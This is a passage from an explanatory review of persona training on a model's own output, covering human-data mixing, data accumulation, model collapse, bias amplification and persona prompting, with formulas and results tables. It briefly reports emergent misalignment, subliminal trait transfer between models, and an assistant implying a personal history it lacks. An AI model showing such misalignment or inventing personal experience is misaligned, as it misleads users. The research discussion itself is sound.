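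This guarantee covers even the worst possible judge, and real judges are seldom that extreme. It also assumes that each model reproduces its training mix exactly, so δ is zero and selection is the only source of growth. Selection still has some effect above the threshold. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward stays above its level in the reference data in every later round, as long as reward varies among the reference samples. Without reference data, the loop eventually produces only the highest-scoring kind of sample.

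One experiment started with small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, and repeatedly trained an image model on a selection of its own output. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and 2,500 were kept, favouring those that a classifier labelled with most confidence. The classes' shares of the pictures became steadily more unequal, even though the selection rule did not explicitly favour any class. When real photographs received two-thirds of the training weight, the shares stayed roughly equal, while the classifier's average confidence rose and then levelled off.

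Those counts suggest that each picture kept was chosen from about 20. If so, the guarantee would have required 95% real data, but two-thirds was enough. The threshold is therefore probably far too strict for ordinary use, though one image experiment is weak evidence for any particular lower figure.

Adding human-written data does less to correct a bad judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) used the same photographs but let an attacker manipulate which samples won. Real data pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of it failed to defend the model. A character judge that consistently prefers the wrong thing also pushes the model in the same direction every round, although it isn't an attacker. Replacing that judge is probably easier than adding enough human-written data to outweigh its choices.

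### What mixing did in text experiments

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) contains the most useful test of including ordinary text in a narrow training set. The researchers studied models trained on a single subject, including some taught false facts through thousands of invented documents. They ran each model and its original on the first few words of unrelated web pages and subtracted one set of activations (the numbers inside the network) from the other. The difference pointed to the training subject. For a model taught false facts about cake baking, the difference translated into words like "culinary", and adding it back while the model wrote made the model bring up recipes in answers to unrelated questions.

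Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by becoming slightly more likely to mention cake, whatever the prompt. When they removed that bias, the models predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better. If every training example comes from the same warm assistant, a verbal tic that turns up in answers about spreadsheets may have a similar cause.

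The researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data to penalise the models for leaning towards the training subject. They kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 web passages. One web passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers, an AI agent that inspected the models could no longer work out what they had learned. With two web passages per document, adding back the activation difference between the original and trained models barely steered the text towards the training subject.

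The models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished at one passage per ten documents, but belief in the facts dropped too. The trade-off was milder in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents likewise weakened both the traces and the learning, so part of the benefit may come from training less on the target.

The result supports mixing web text into character training to stop a persona from leaking into places where it doesn't belong. It is much weaker evidence about how often a tic appears in chats, and it comes from a single round of training on facts. The same study found readable traces in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment is much closer to a character trait than a false fact is, but the main mixing experiment covered only the false-fact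 models.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did run a loop, and compared it with training on human text alone. They used Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. Their bias measure was the gap between men and women in how often the model picked the right profession from a biography. After a first round on the human biographies the gap stood at 13.18 points. It then developed as follows, with each model continuing from the last:

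| Training text in later rounds | Gap at the end | Highest gap on the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same human biographies | 12.57 | 12.57 |
| Model-written, continuing a human opening | 19.38 | 20.37 |
| Model-written, after three human examples | 13.45 | 18.82 |

Repeated training alone didn't widen the gap, so the model-written text must have caused the rise in the second row. The third row is harder to interpret because the gap rose and then fell while the model was losing its ability to recognise professions at all. Some figures change by more than four points between neighbouring rounds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

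Examples that a model completes from a human-written opening don't count towards h, because the theorem is about whole human-written examples, in which a person also chose how the text continues. In the second row, each biography began with 30 tokens of human text and the model wrote the rest. People had written nearly half of the words on average, but the gap still grew by six points.

This study didn't test a mix of human and model-written text, so we can't tell from it how much human text would have been enough. Kovač and colleagues varied the share of model-written text. On one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed over 20 generations when there was one model-written post for every 15 human ones. The losses grew as the model-written share rose to an eighth and then a quarter. On that dataset, the losses were about as large with 50% human text as with much smaller shares.

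The δ/h formula predicts a different pattern, with the greatest differences at the smallest human shares. The formula and the result need not conflict, because quality doesn't fall steadily and can't keep falling forever. The pattern also differed on other datasets. Quality fell little at any ratio on senators' tweets, and it fell most at intermediate ratios on Wikipedia text. No single human share will be right for every kind of text, and none of these experiments measured a persona trait. Developers therefore have only the formula and a pilot run to help them choose the share for a character.

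### What human data cost

Dilution is the drawback that shows most clearly in the recursion, and human data written in character mostly avoids it. But writing that data takes a lot of work. The last stage of Open Character Training uses 12,000 self-written transcripts per persona, so a developer would need to add 4,000 human-written ones to make the mix a quarter human, or 12,000 to make it half. If a good transcript takes a writer 30 minutes, 4,000 of them take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

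The theorem also assumes new human examples in every round. Reusing old ones is easier, but it can erode the model's general knowledge. Proskurina and colleagues trained a model on the same human-written biographies five times. This kept the model's bias from growing, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42 to 35. That was only slightly better than the 32 it reached when trained on model-written continuations of human openings.

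When a large team writes the answers, their average warmth sets the anchor, but the differences between writers also enter the training data, and the assistant may learn several slightly different personalities. Style guides and editing reduce these differences but may give all the writers the same favourite phrases. If some writers draft with a chatbot, the real human share is lower than the recorded one, and the tic returns in text labelled as human-written.

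Human answers can also be harder for models to learn from. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), Xuan Ren, Biao Wu and Lingqiao Liu found that models often improved more after training on answers written by a language model than on human ones, especially in reasoning tasks. They attribute this partly to familiarity, because the model-written answers were already more predictable to the model before training. An unfamiliar answer changes the weights more, and some of those changes may be unrelated to the character.

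Familiar text is easier for a model to learn, but it resembles what the model would have written anyway, including its tics. The model can pick up new phrasing from the unfamiliar parts of a human answer. A developer could have a model lightly rewrite human answers to make them easier to learn, but each rewrite would remove some of the difference that made them worth buying.

Human-written data can also teach a model unwanted traits. Before Proskurina and colleagues trained their model, there was a 10.32-point gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. One round of training on human-written biographies, meant to teach it about professions, raised the gap to 13.18 points, with no model-written text involved. Letters, interviews and stories chosen for their warmth will likewise contain people with opinions, tempers and habits, so a developer should score human-written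 data for unwanted traits as carefully as the model's own.

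## Accumulating data across rounds instead of replacing it

Paying people for new answers every round is expensive, but a developer already has the training data from earlier rounds. If warmth has risen from 60 to 70 over several rounds, the earliest examples are the least warm, and training on them again alongside the newest ones lowers the average warmth of the data. In theory, this helps even if a model wrote all the examples.

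Suppose each round produces 12,000 transcripts, as the last stage of Open Character Training does. The developer can reuse them in several ways:

- **Keep everything.** Round 10 trains on all 120,000 transcripts, of which the newest make up a tenth.
- **Keep everything, but train on a fixed-size sample.** Round 10 draws 12,000 transcripts at random from the 120,000, so training takes no longer than it did in round 1.
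- **Keep only the first round.** Each training set mixes the newest transcripts with some from round 1, and the developer discards everything in between.

Roe and colleagues replaced all the data every round, so their experiments can't show how any of these policies affects a persona trait. The evidence on these policies comes from work on model collapse and political bias.

### Generations of children's stories

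Early studies of model collapse mostly replaced the data each round and found that the models got worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested keeping the old data. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on that dataset alone or on all the datasets so far, including the original stories.

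They scored the models by their loss on stories kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Fourth, replacing with matched dataset size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, writing with low randomness | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not reported |
| The same, with a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
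| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Replacing the data each round made every model worse, while accumulating it made them slightly better. By the tenth round of replacement, the small GPT-2's loss had reached 2.91, or 9.85 when the models wrote with low randomness. The eighth Llama model in a replacement chain produced phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

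Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from. To control for this, in the runs shown in the last column, each model wrote enough new stories to match the size of the accumulated dataset, but the researchers still discarded the old ones. The loss still rose, but more slowly. For the small GPT-2, the extra text explains about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, and the old stories explain the rest.

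Replacing data did far more damage when the models generated text with low randomness, but accumulating it still worked. The accumulating runs on text lasted only four or five rounds, however. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic, and accumulation kept later models close to that text, including any recurring patterns in it.

Accumulating data worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a chain of image models on celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses largely disappeared. A rarely used part of a character, such as an occasional dry joke, might fade in the same way even if the developer keeps all the old data.

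### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a much simpler learner, a linear model that predicts an output from d inputs. Each round has T examples, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ². The fitted model labels the examples for the next round, and new noise enters. If the data are replaced, the expected squared error of the nth model, by an earlier result of Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, is

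σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so with accumulation the error never exceeds that multiple of the first model's error. After ten rounds, the error is 1.55 times the first model's with accumulation and ten times with replacement.

The squares come from the way random errors combine. In the accumulating chain, the nth model's total error is proportional to

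E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + ... + Eₙ/n

where Eᵢ is the noise that enters in round i. That noise counts for less in later rounds because it affects only a fraction 1/i of the data when it arrives. The errors are also independent, so some push the model up and others push it down. For independent errors, the expected squares add up, which turns 1/i into 1/i² and keeps the total finite.

The proof therefore relies on errors that point in random directions, and it doesn't cover a persona trait that training strengthens every round, because that error always points the same way.

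### The dispute over collapse

Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. These include any increase in error on real data, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases, and outputs unlike anything in the real data.

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to generate faces, adding its pictures to a fixed set of real ones. The model's error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the real pictures only delays collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that it avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

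The amount of real data needed is just as contested. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving the model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, likewise write that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that training on synthetic data alone makes it inevitable. In the linear model, however, the error stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero over successive rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that one well-known theorem is commonly misread. It shows that enough real data prevents collapse, but not that less real data must cause it.

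These results are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. A character-training set may be entirely synthetic, so the developer mainly needs to know whether the model will keep getting worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse when a model trains on its own output, so real data may not be the only remedy. The judge in a character pipeline could verify quality in this way, but it would also spread any habit it scores highly.

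Researchers are less sure about training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss rose slowly when real and synthetic data accumulated but each model trained on a subset of fixed size. The position paper, which shares some authors, says the loss appears to stabilise under this policy but notes that nobody has proved that it does. The two accounts may differ only because a slow rise can take many rounds to become visible.

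Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This is a fair objection to predictions about models trained on the web, but it doesn't apply to character training, where a developer can easily delete the last round's dataset and may want to.

The dispute also provides little evidence about traits, which can grow while the writing stays fluent, as they did in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for accumulation concern average error on real data, and that researchers had not yet connected the other definitions of model collapse to how data carry over between rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list the amplification of artefacts from earlier models as a separate phenomenon that needs its own study.

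### A steady push still adds up

Taori and Hashimoto's recursion can be used to estimate how accumulation affects a trait when no human text is available. Suppose the push from training is always δ = 2 points and every round contributes the same number of examples. The first dataset sets the baseline, so its excess is 0.

1. The first model trains on that dataset and ends up 2 points above it.
2. The second training set is half original data and half output from the first model, so its average excess is 1. The second model ends up at 3.
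3. The third training set contains equal parts with excesses of 0, 2 and 3, which average 1.67. The third model ends up at 3.67.

In general, the nth model exceeds the first dataset by

δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

These are the same fractions that appeared in the linear model, but without the squares, because the pushes all point in the same direction and never cancel. This sum has no upper limit. It does grow very slowly:

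| Policy, with δ = 2 | After 5 models | After 10 | After 20 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace | 10 | 20 | 40 | none |
| Keep everything | 4.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 | none |
| First round as 10% of each set | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| First round as half of each set | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

A chain that keeps all its data would need more than 12,000 rounds to gain the 20 points that replacement adds in ten rounds. No developer will run that many, so the lack of a ceiling is mostly a theoretical concern. Keeping 10% of the first round sets a ceiling but performs worse over any realistic number of rounds. A fixed-size random sample has the same expected trait level as the whole pool, so it should follow the second row, with some sampling noise.

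Accumulating data slows the trait's growth but doesn't remove the push behind it. If the developer drops the old data after round 10, the trait goes back to gaining about 2 points per round. Accumulation also makes the push harder to detect. Between the first model and the sixth, the trait rises by 10 points under replacement but only 2.9 under accumulation, and a noisy judge could easily miss the smaller rise. The developer should therefore measure growth with replacement before deciding whether accumulation is enough.

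Accumulation helps even more when a judge's choices multiply the frequency of a habit. Suppose a phrase opens 1 answer in 100 in the first dataset, each model copies its training data exactly, and the judge's choices double the phrase's frequency every round. With replacement, the frequency grows exponentially, and the seventh model opens 64 answers in 100 with the phrase. With accumulation, growth is roughly linear and the seventh model uses the phrase in only 4 answers in 100, because doubling a small rate adds little to a large pool of old answers.

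This arithmetic does not apply to continual DPO. Pairs from earlier rounds also favour the trait over its absence, though less strongly, so adding them to the training set would add more training signal in the same direction.

### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested accumulation on political leaning, which is closer to a trait. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles about US politics, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write continuations of 64-token pieces of the articles and trained it further on its own text, repeating this for ten generations. A second model, trained to recognise political leanings, classified the output.

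GPT-2 leaned right before this training began. The classifier labelled 46.8% of its articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. The right-leaning share rose to 54.5% after training on the balanced articles and climbed well above that in later generations. This happened with all three text-generation methods Wang and colleagues tried.

The writing also got worse. By the fourth generation, a continuation of an article about Donald Trump kept repeating "He is a man of action," and this repetition had grown along with the bias. By the tenth, much of the text was incoherent, even though perplexity, a common measure of how predictable text is to a model, had mostly improved. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a developer who checks only perplexity could think the model was improving.

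Wang and colleagues tested three mitigations. In all of them, GPT-2 wrote by always choosing its most probable next token.

- **Overfitting** follows Taori and Hashimoto in training five times as long, with 25 passes over the data instead of 5. This reduced the bias in early generations but not in later ones, and the text became even worse.
- **Preservation** mixes a random 10% of the real articles into every round.
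- **Accumulation** keeps all the earlier datasets and adds the new one.

In the first version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues called both Preservation and Accumulation effective against bias amplification and model collapse, and reported that the bias shrank. In the published version (2025), they instead write that "bias amplification persists even when model collapse is mitigated".

A second experiment in the revised paper helps explain the change. In the first, which started from balanced data, Accumulation ended with 42.7% of articles leaning right at generation 10. That is well above a third, but the bias had not grown uncontrollably. The second started from data that leaned towards the centre, and the centre-leaning share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite Preservation. Wang and colleagues didn't test Accumulation from that start, so the failure is direct evidence against preserving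 a tenth of the original data, but only indirect evidence against keeping everything.

Old data, like human text, pull a model only towards what they contain. Balanced articles counteract GPT-2's lean to the right, but centre-leaning articles don't counteract a lean to the centre. Wang and colleagues similarly warned in the first version of their paper that both methods may fail if the training data are themselves biased. Character training looks more like the centre-leaning experiment, because the developer deliberately fills the first round with the trait that the old data must keep from becoming too strong. Accumulation might still slow the trait's growth, as expected from the harmonic sum, but nobody has shown this when the first round is already full of the trait.

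Wang and colleagues also give two reasons for treating amplification and collapse as separate problems. One is a simulation in which they repeatedly fitted a curve to data drawn from the previous curve. The true average was 0.5, but they weighted the data points using an earlier, biased fit with an average of 0.6. The curve drifted towards 0.6, even though the samples were large enough to make random error negligible. Without the weighting, it did not drift. This supports the idea that a consistent bias persists even when random error is negligible, although the researchers built the bias into the simulation.

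Their other argument, which is weaker than the simulation, is based on GPT-2's weights. Across 66 versions of the model, they found 553 neurons whose weights changed along with the political bias, and only one whose weights changed along with text quality. They take the small overlap as a sign that the two have different mechanisms. But with only one neuron in the second group, hardly any overlap was possible, and the analysis finds correlations rather than causes.

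### What it costs to keep old data

Keeping the data from every earlier round makes each round of training longer than the last. Ten rounds require training on 55 datasets' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 10), compared with 10 under replacement. That is manageable for a set of 12,000 transcripts, but less so if the developer repeats all ten rounds for several personas or random seeds. Training each round on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data avoids the extra training, though storage still grows.

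Continuing each round from the last model's weights creates a further problem. By round 10, the model has trained on the first transcripts in ten separate rounds and may start to recite them. Re-initialising the weights each round avoids this, because each model then trains on the transcripts only in its own round.

Quirks in the first round are harder to remove when data accumulate. If 4% of the first dataset opens with a stock phrase and no later data do, the rate in the pool falls to 0.4% by round 10. If the developer instead makes the first round half of every training set, the rate never drops below 2%. This second policy has the lowest ceiling on growth, but it also preserves the most early mistakes. The first dataset is therefore worth editing more carefully than any later one, and it may be worth paying people to write part of it.

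Keeping old data also slows changes that the developer wants. Suppose the first five datasets score 70 for warmth, and the developer then revises the constitution to target 60. Even if every new example scores 60, the sixth training set averages 68.3. After five new datasets the average is still 65, and after fifteen it is 62.5. The average may also hide contradictory examples. If the assistant was meant to comfort people before giving advice under the old constitution but to ask first under the new one, the training set contains both behaviours for similar prompts. The model may then switch between them unpredictably instead of settling on something in the middle. It is unclear how badly this would damage a real character, because the goal stayed fixed throughout each of the experiments above.

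Deleting only the old answers that visibly break the new constitution may not be enough, because answers that look harmless may still pass on unwanted traits. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait, such as a preference for owls, from a teacher's data that have nothing to do with it. The effect appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same original model, as is normal when a developer trains successive versions of an assistant. These experiments covered a single round, and Xie and Hu leave open whether such traits last through several.

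A safer response to a major revision is to empty the pool and start again, but the developer then loses the large pool that kept growth slow. With a push of 2 points, the first three models after the restart gain a total of 3.7 points, more than the next seventeen combined. If a model that has already drifted writes the new pool's first dataset, its excess becomes the baseline for every later round, so the developer should score that dataset against the new constitution before training on it.

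## Varying prompts, personas and source models when generating data

Human-written text and data from earlier rounds dilute what the latest model writes. A developer can also change what the model writes in the first place, by asking for it in more varied ways. Each training example offers four things to vary:

| What varies | Example | Does the model learn to imitate it? | Risk to a consistent character |
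| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic and form of the prompt | A broken spreadsheet, a family quarrel, a request for a letter | No | Low |
| Persona of the simulated user | A curt electrician, a chatty student | No | Low, unless the assistant starts to sound like the user |
| Persona of the assistant | A blunt version and a gentle one | Yes | High |
| Model that writes the answer | Llama for some answers, Gemma for others | Yes | Depends on how well each model keeps to the character |

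When developers fine-tune a chat model, they usually compute the loss only on the assistant's words. The user's message is context, so the model can learn how to answer a curt electrician without learning to write like one. But it does learn to write like the personas that produced the assistant's answers. Suppose half of those answers come from a persona that scores 90 for warmth and half from one that scores 50. The average of 70 may be what the developer wanted, but none of the answers are in character. If the prompts don't indicate which persona should answer, the trained model may be effusive with one user and brisk with the next.

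Varying the topics of prompts has a limited effect on a model's habits. Say a stock phrase opens 10% of answers to people in distress and 1% of all other answers. If 60% of the prompts come from people in distress, the phrase opens 6.4% of the training answers. Cutting their share of the prompts to 20% lowers the figure to 2.8%. But the phrase still opens 10% of answers to people in distress, and a model can learn that pattern. If a habit is equally common on every topic, changing the mix of topics doesn't make it less common.

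### Ten requests against 2,000 conversations

The self-written stage of Open Character Training prompts the same model both narrowly and broadly. The self-reflections are narrow because the model answers each request 1,000 times, and those answers differ only through the random choice of words. The self-conversations are broader because each message becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early difference can make two conversations very different. In one conversation, two copies of the sarcastic persona ended up describing in great detail how paint dries.

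Maiya and colleagues credited the conversations' more varied prose with making model collapse less severe, but they observed this effect rather than measuring it. They trained on both kinds of transcript together and compared the result with DPO alone, so the benefit could come from either kind. They left varying the amount, diversity or source of the self-written data to future work.

The conversations and reflections differ in amount and system prompt as well as variety. If each turn is one message, the conversations supply 20,000 messages and the reflections 10,000. During training, the conversations keep a short system prompt telling the model that it is talking to a copy of itself, while the reflections have none, so the model may partly tie what it learns from the conversations to that unusual setting. A fair test would be to train one model on each kind, with equal amounts of text,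 and compare trait levels and phrase counts in ordinary chats.

More freedom doesn't always help. Maiya and colleagues settled on ten turns because shorter conversations lacked creativity and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand. Varied prose can also repeat a sentence pattern. In their excerpt from a conversation between two copies of the flourishing persona, a contribution might be measured "less by" one thing "and more by" another, and in the next sentence fulfilment lies "not in" one thing "but" in another. One excerpt doesn't show whether the other 1,999 conversations repeat this pattern, but a count of different words wouldn't detect it.

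### Measuring variety of style

A common measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of texts:

D = average of d(i, j) over all pairs of answers i and j

The result depends on what d compares. One simple choice is the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all features found in either text that appear in only one of them. It is 0 for identical sets of features and 1 for sets with nothing in common.

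Here are four made-up answers:

| Subject | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet | Let's sit with that for a moment. A circular reference isn't a failure, it's a clue. Which cell did you edit last? |
| Redundancy | Let's sit with that for a moment. A layoff isn't a verdict, it's an interruption. Who have you told so far? |
| Baking | Let's sit with that for a moment. A flat loaf isn't a mistake, it's a lesson. How warm is your kitchen? |
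| Running | Let's sit with that for a moment. A sore knee isn't weakness, it's information. |

If the features are the words about the subject, no two answers share a feature. All six distances are 1, so D is 1, its highest possible value.

The features could instead be three habits: the opening phrase, the "isn't X, it's Y" pattern and the closing question. The first three answers have all three habits, so the distances between them are all 0. The answer about running has the first two habits but lacks the closing question, so its distance from each of the other three answers is 1/3. D is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17.

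Jaccard distance is even worse at detecting repeated stock phrases in longer answers. If two answers each contain 100 distinct words and share only the ten in their stock phrases, the distance between them is 1 − 10/190, or about 0.95.

Nobody can list every writing habit in advance, so researchers also use style embeddings. A style embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts written in a similar style get similar numbers. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used these embeddings to measure the average distance between pairs of messages.

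A low D score for style isn't always bad in character training, since a consistent character also makes answers resemble one another. Developers want answers that keep the same trait level but are worded differently. D alone doesn't distinguish consistent warmth from a repeated stock phrase, so developers need to read it alongside the trait scores.

### Giving the simulated user a persona

Much of the work on persona prompting goes back to Persona Hub (2024), a large collection of short descriptions of people. A developer adds one of these descriptions, such as "a retired bus driver who grows dahlias", to a prompt and asks the model for a message that this person might send.

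Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether persona prompting makes generated text more varied. Model-written prompts were significantly less diverse than human-written ones. Adding personas made the models' responses more varied in vocabulary, especially with larger models, but detailed persona descriptions added barely more variety than coarse ones.

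Doan and colleagues offer a likely reason. Of the 200,000 personas that Persona Hub released, only 1.4% mention how the person writes. Adding biographical detail gives a model more to write about but no instruction to write in a different style.

Their own profiles describe the person's background and, separately, their typing habits: capital letters, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure and greetings. To compare formats, they took 800 existing prompts, matched each to a persona, and had a model rewrite the prompt in that person's voice. They varied only the format of the persona description, and a second model judged the results.

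| Description given to the rewriting model | Length in words | Adopts the persona's style | Keeps the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| One sentence, as in Persona Hub | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Attributes and a free description of writing style | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory profile | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

By edit distance, rewrites with a one-sentence persona differed from the original prompts almost twice as much as rewrites without one, but they barely moved towards the way that person would write. The judge saw the personas in PersonaFactory's own format, which could have favoured it, but the ranking held when other judges saw a neutral list of attributes instead. In a separate comparison, real profiles with hand-written style descriptions did just as well, so a developer may not need the elaborate format.

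Rewriting messages with user personas made synthetic messages more varied in style but made real users' messages less varied. The average distance between messages in the style embedding rose from 0.274 to 0.744 in one synthetic dataset and from 0.567 to 0.801 in another, but fell from 0.857 to 0.737 for messages from real users. A developer who has real user messages should therefore use them as they are and apply personas only to synthetic prompts.

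Rewriting messages with personas can also exaggerate users' style. In the synthetic datasets, 0.5% of the original messages began with a lowercase letter, compared with 43% after rewriting and 27% for real users. Two outside judges found PersonaFactory's messages 7 to 12 points less natural than rewrites without a persona. An instruction to use at most two style markers per message, such as an emoji, a greeting or slang, closed that gap while keeping most of the style.

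### How varied users affect the assistant

More varied users don't necessarily make an assistant more varied. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, on 100,000 conversations with identical user messages and three versions of the assistant's answers. They then gave the models 300 new requests, each written in 12 different users' voices, and measured the average style distance among the 12 replies to each request.

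| Instructions given to the model that wrote the training answers | Llama: style distance | Llama: replies with headings | Apertus: style distance | Apertus: replies with headings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.187 | 71.5% | 0.185 | 75.1% |
| The user's persona | 0.293 | 12.9% | 0.380 | 10.2% |
| The user's persona and one of 12 assistant styles | 0.313 | 8.2% | 0.275 | 7.4% |

With no instructions, the writing model answered every kind of user in its default manner, and the trained models learned that manner. Their replies were the least varied of the three, so a developer who varies only the users may still end up with a highly uniform assistant. For comparison, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.254 and used headings in 6.5% of its replies.

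The benefit in the second row may not come from the personas alone. The prompt that described the user also banned em dashes and openers such as "Certainly!", and allowed emoji only if the user's style included them. The comparison changes the persona and these style rules together. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Varied users can also weaken the character. All three fine-tuned Llama models matched the user's formality more closely than Meta's version did, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.51, compared with 0.18 for Meta's. Some adaptation is polite, but the assistant sometimes picked up the user's habits too. In one published example, a Swiss user often ends his questions with "ok?", and the assistant does the same when it asks in German how it can help. In another, it copies the user's slang and adds "don't ask how i know this", which implies a personal history. The automatic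 check for invented personal experience didn't catch that line.

Keeping the old answers and restyling only the users' messages avoids some of this copying, but it can make a model worse at following explicit instructions. When Doan and colleagues trained a newer version of Apertus this way, its score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 67.9% to 64.1%. With answers written for the restyled messages, the score was 69.7%.

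The 12 assistant styles are the closest this work comes to varying the assistant's own persona. They include an energetic, informal style, compact expert prose and a gentle tone for stressful topics. The instructions required the writing model to keep every fact the answer needed. Even so, a judge found that only 40.0% of the styled replies had the same content as the default answer, while two default answers to the same message agreed 59.6% of the time. The styled replies were much shorter, which may explain part of the gap. But if a change of presentation can alter what an assistant tells people, a change of personality could do so more easily.

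Adding a style can also make replies less likely to follow a developer's explicit instructions. In 200 conversations whose system prompt set a checkable rule, such as a maximum of three sentences, replies followed the rule 86% of the time without an added style and 58% with one. Placing the rule last, as an override, raised the 58% to only 66%.

A safer approach is to give the writing model the same constitution for every example and vary only what the constitution leaves open, such as an answer's length, layout or amount of jargon. Scores for candour or warmth should then be about the same in every variant.

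### Asking for unlikely answers

A developer can also keep the same prompts and personas but ask the model for less common answers. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model write several answers and estimate how probable each one is. The developer can then pick the improbable answers or ask for them directly.

In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write life stories based on the answers of people in a large US survey, so the facts differed from person to person. The structure and language were still remarkably similar, and the stories of several unrelated people included memories of a kitchen floor and a fluorescent lamp. In the one full story they print, an optometrist remembers sitting on a kitchen floor at eight, fluorescent lights buzzing in a school laboratory at fifteen, and one flickering in a break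 room when he loses his job.

When they added verbalized sampling, even the improbable stories kept such markers. This is a remark in an appendix about one model, without counts, and all the stories followed the same interview format, which may have encouraged the sameness. A developer should still expect the same problem with verbal tics, because a text can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with its style:

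p(answer) = p(content) × p(style, given the content)

Suppose a model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper with probability 0.001 and an ordinary office story with probability 0.2, and puts the same stock phrase in 90% of each. A lighthouse story with the phrase then has a probability of 0.0009, and an office story without it has a probability of 0.02, about 22 times as high. A request for improbable stories will therefore produce lighthouse stories with the phrase long before it produces office stories without it.

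Improbable answers are also more likely to be out of character. If a model is warm in 95% of its answers, asking for rare answers makes the other 5% more common in the data. The developer could limit this by using verbalized sampling only to invent topics and user messages, then having the model answer them normally.

### Using several source models

One model's stock phrases are often rare in another's writing, so splitting the answers among several models dilutes them. If four models each write a quarter of the answers, and one uses a phrase in 8% of its answers while the others almost never use it, the phrase appears in about 2% of the data. But the other three models have their own habits, so the data may end up with four slightly overused phrases instead of one heavily overused phrase. Using several models also doesn't dilute a habit they all share.

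Models from other developers can also anchor the data if they stay the same from round to round. In the δ/h formula, h is then the share of examples these models write. They are much cheaper than human writers, but they anchor the data to their own character, including its habits.

Source models differ in character. Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits at a time and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge identified the trait from the answer, and about 150 traits were ranked by how often the model chose them. Before character training, Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards enthusiastic and even anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before character training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. A developer could therefore give several models the same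 character training before they write data for one another, which should reduce the conflict between their traits. However, the traits are single words such as "pedantic", so the rankings can't show whether the models' favourite phrases also converged.

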